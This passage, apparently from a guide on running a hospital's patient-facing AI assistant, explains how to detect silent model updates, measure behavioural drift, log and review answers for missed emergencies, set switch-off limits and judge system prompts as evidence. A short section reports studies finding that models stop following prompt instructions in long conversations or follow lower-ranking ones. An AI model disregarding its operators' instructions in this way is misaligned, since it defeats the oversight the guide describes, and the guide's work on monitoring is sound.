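An operator can't always tell when it has received a new version of a model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered identifiers with a date or version number, but only two published a list showing which dated version a general name currently stands for. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" available from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

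Requesting a dated version is the obvious precaution, but only five of the 41 models that Flathers and colleagues used came with one. Even with a dated version, the supplier can change a safety filter, a hidden prompt or the routing of requests around the model. Abraham and Bucknall found no company whose published information lets an outsider confirm that the system in service is the one in the safety report. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* describes small tests in which behaviour varied by hosting service, by language and over 30 days, though the researchers couldn't attribute the variation to a particular cause.

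So the hospital has to retest after every change it makes and also at fixed intervals when it has changed nothing. *RADE* (2026) recommends two sets of questions for each update: a permanent one, to compare versions, and a fresh one, to see how the system copes with new material. If *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* does with message *x* (answer, decline or escalate), the drift between two versions is

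*D* = P(*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*))

Suppose the new version escalates 12 of 1,000 messages that the old one answered, and answers 12 that the old one escalated. The number of escalations is unchanged, but *D* is 2.4%, and a clinician should read those 24 messages. Some of the changes may be improvements and others may be due to chance, so the hospital should first run the old version twice and compare the results to see how much varies by chance. *D* also doesn't count an answer that changes from "wait ten days" to "wait two days", because both versions answered. *RADE* therefore combines *D* with grading of the answers' content.

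How much to retest depends on the change.

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new name in the supplier's replies | The whole test set, including hidden cases |
| New sentence in the system prompt | The whole permanent set, because one instruction can weaken another |
| New or revised leaflet | All questions on its subject, and all emergencies |
| New trigger phrase | All emergencies, and routine questions to count false alarms |
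| Nothing known | Fifty emergencies every night |

The nightly run will catch a warning that disappears altogether, but not a gradual decline. With 50 cases, at least one miss occurs on 39% of nights if the true miss rate is 1%, and on 78% if it is 3%. The hospital has to combine several weeks of results to distinguish the two rates, and those results still cover only the same 50 cases.

### What to log and which answers to read

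To find out why an answer went wrong, the hospital needs a record of everything that went into it. For each message, the software should store:

- the patient's words and the earlier conversation
- the versions of the prompt and the leaflets, and the passages that the search returned
- the model name in the supplier's reply
- the decisions of the router, the triggers and the checkers
- the text that the patient actually saw, and when

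These logs are medical records, so the hospital has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

Reading a random sample of answers is a poor way to find missed emergencies. In the invented example, the medium triggers flag 670 messages a month, and the other 9,330 contain 20 emergencies. A reviewer who reads 300 of those 9,330 has just over a 50% chance of seeing none of the 20.

The wide triggers would raise too many alarms for staff to act on, but the reviewer can use them to choose which messages to read. If they flag everything the medium triggers do, they add 996 messages, 16 of them emergencies. The reviewer can expect to find about five emergencies in 300 of these, and can check whether the model gave the warning on its own. She then multiplies what she finds by 996/300 to estimate the monthly total.

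That leaves 8,334 messages that neither setting flags. In the example, four of them are emergencies, but the hospital doesn't know this. If it reads a random sample of 300 and finds no emergencies, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 83 among the 8,334. If it still finds none after six months and 1,800 messages, the bound falls to 14 a month. This sampling is slow but worth keeping, because it is the only part of the review that doesn't depend on the triggers.

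The hospital can also use its emergency department records, not just the logs, to find missed emergencies. Each week, it can list the patients who arrived in the department within three days of using the assistant, and a clinician can read their conversations first. Patients who went to another hospital, or who died at home, won't be on the list.

### When to switch the assistant off

The people who run the assistant should agree on the limits before release, because they will find it hard to decide calmly after a patient has come to harm. Dussert proposes a minimum score for each criterion, so that a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. A model that falls below any minimum goes out of service until it passes again. The hospital's limits might look like this (all figures are invented).

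| Signal | Action |
|---|---|
| The screen shows a wrong emergency number | Switch off the whole assistant at once |
| A wrong answer may have contributed to serious harm | Switch off that topic the same day, until clinicians know the cause |
| Reviewers confirm five missed emergencies in a month | Switch off questions about symptoms |
| The supplier's replies contain a new model name | Use fixed answers only, until the new version passes the test |
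| Two alerts in one night stay unopened for ten minutes | Switch off questions about symptoms until morning |

The limit is five misses a month, above the tolerated average of two, because the monthly count varies by chance. An assistant that averages two will reach five in about one month in 19, and six in one month in 60. These odds hold only if reviewers find every miss. If they find only half, the limit should drop to three or four.

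Going back to the previous version is often quicker than repairing the new one, but it works only while the supplier still offers the old model. The hospital therefore also needs a plain page that can replace the assistant within minutes, with the emergency number, the ward's telephone number and the leaflets. Someone on duty at night must have the authority to make the switch without calling a meeting, and should have practised it.

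### What a system prompt can prove

An outsider who has to judge the assistant, such as an inspector or a purchaser, may ask to see its system prompt, which is short, readable and easy to send. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, argue that the prompt shows what the developer intended rather than what the system does. A regulator who approves the wording may be approving well-meant instructions that the model ignores. A dishonest company could also write a prompt that satisfies the regulator but shape the model's behaviour by other means, such as further training.

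They support this with a review published two months earlier, *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026). They collected claims about system prompts from 287 papers and found contradictions about nearly every purpose a prompt might serve. Some papers report that instructions reduce unsafe answers or keep behaviour consistent, while others report that models stop following them in long conversations or follow lower-ranking instructions instead. They call the resulting danger a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to satisfy a rule but doesn't produce the required behaviour. The review counts claims without comparing the strength of the experiments behind them, so it shows how unsettled the evidence is but doesn't give a failure rate.

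Public rules already rely on system prompts to some extent. Under a US order of July 2025, companies that sell language models to federal agencies can disclose a system prompt as evidence of political neutrality. The implementing memorandum doesn't clearly require anyone to test what the prompt does. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models is stricter, since evaluators receive the prompt and also test the model. But according to Neumann and colleagues, the code doesn't require a version history or a new evaluation when the prompt changes.

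Reading a prompt can reveal faults quickly. An assessor can see without running a test that "Be brief" competes with the warning in the discharge assistant's first prompt. Neumann and colleagues also see value in a prompt's history, which can show who changed an instruction, when and why, and whether the company's practice matched its public promises. That history is much stronger evidence when each version is recorded with its test results, as in these invented entries.

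| Prompt version | Change and reason | Approved by | Missed emergencies in the test | False alarms among 500 routine questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | First version released | Head of emergency medicine | 3 of 773 | 21 |
| 8 | Added "on the stairs" to the list of symptoms, after a missed clot | Head of emergency medicine | 1 of 773 | 38 |
| 9 | Shortened the section on tone, after complaints about length | Nobody | Not tested | Not tested |

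An assessor with this record would ask the hospital to go back to version 8, even though version 9 may have the best wording of the three.
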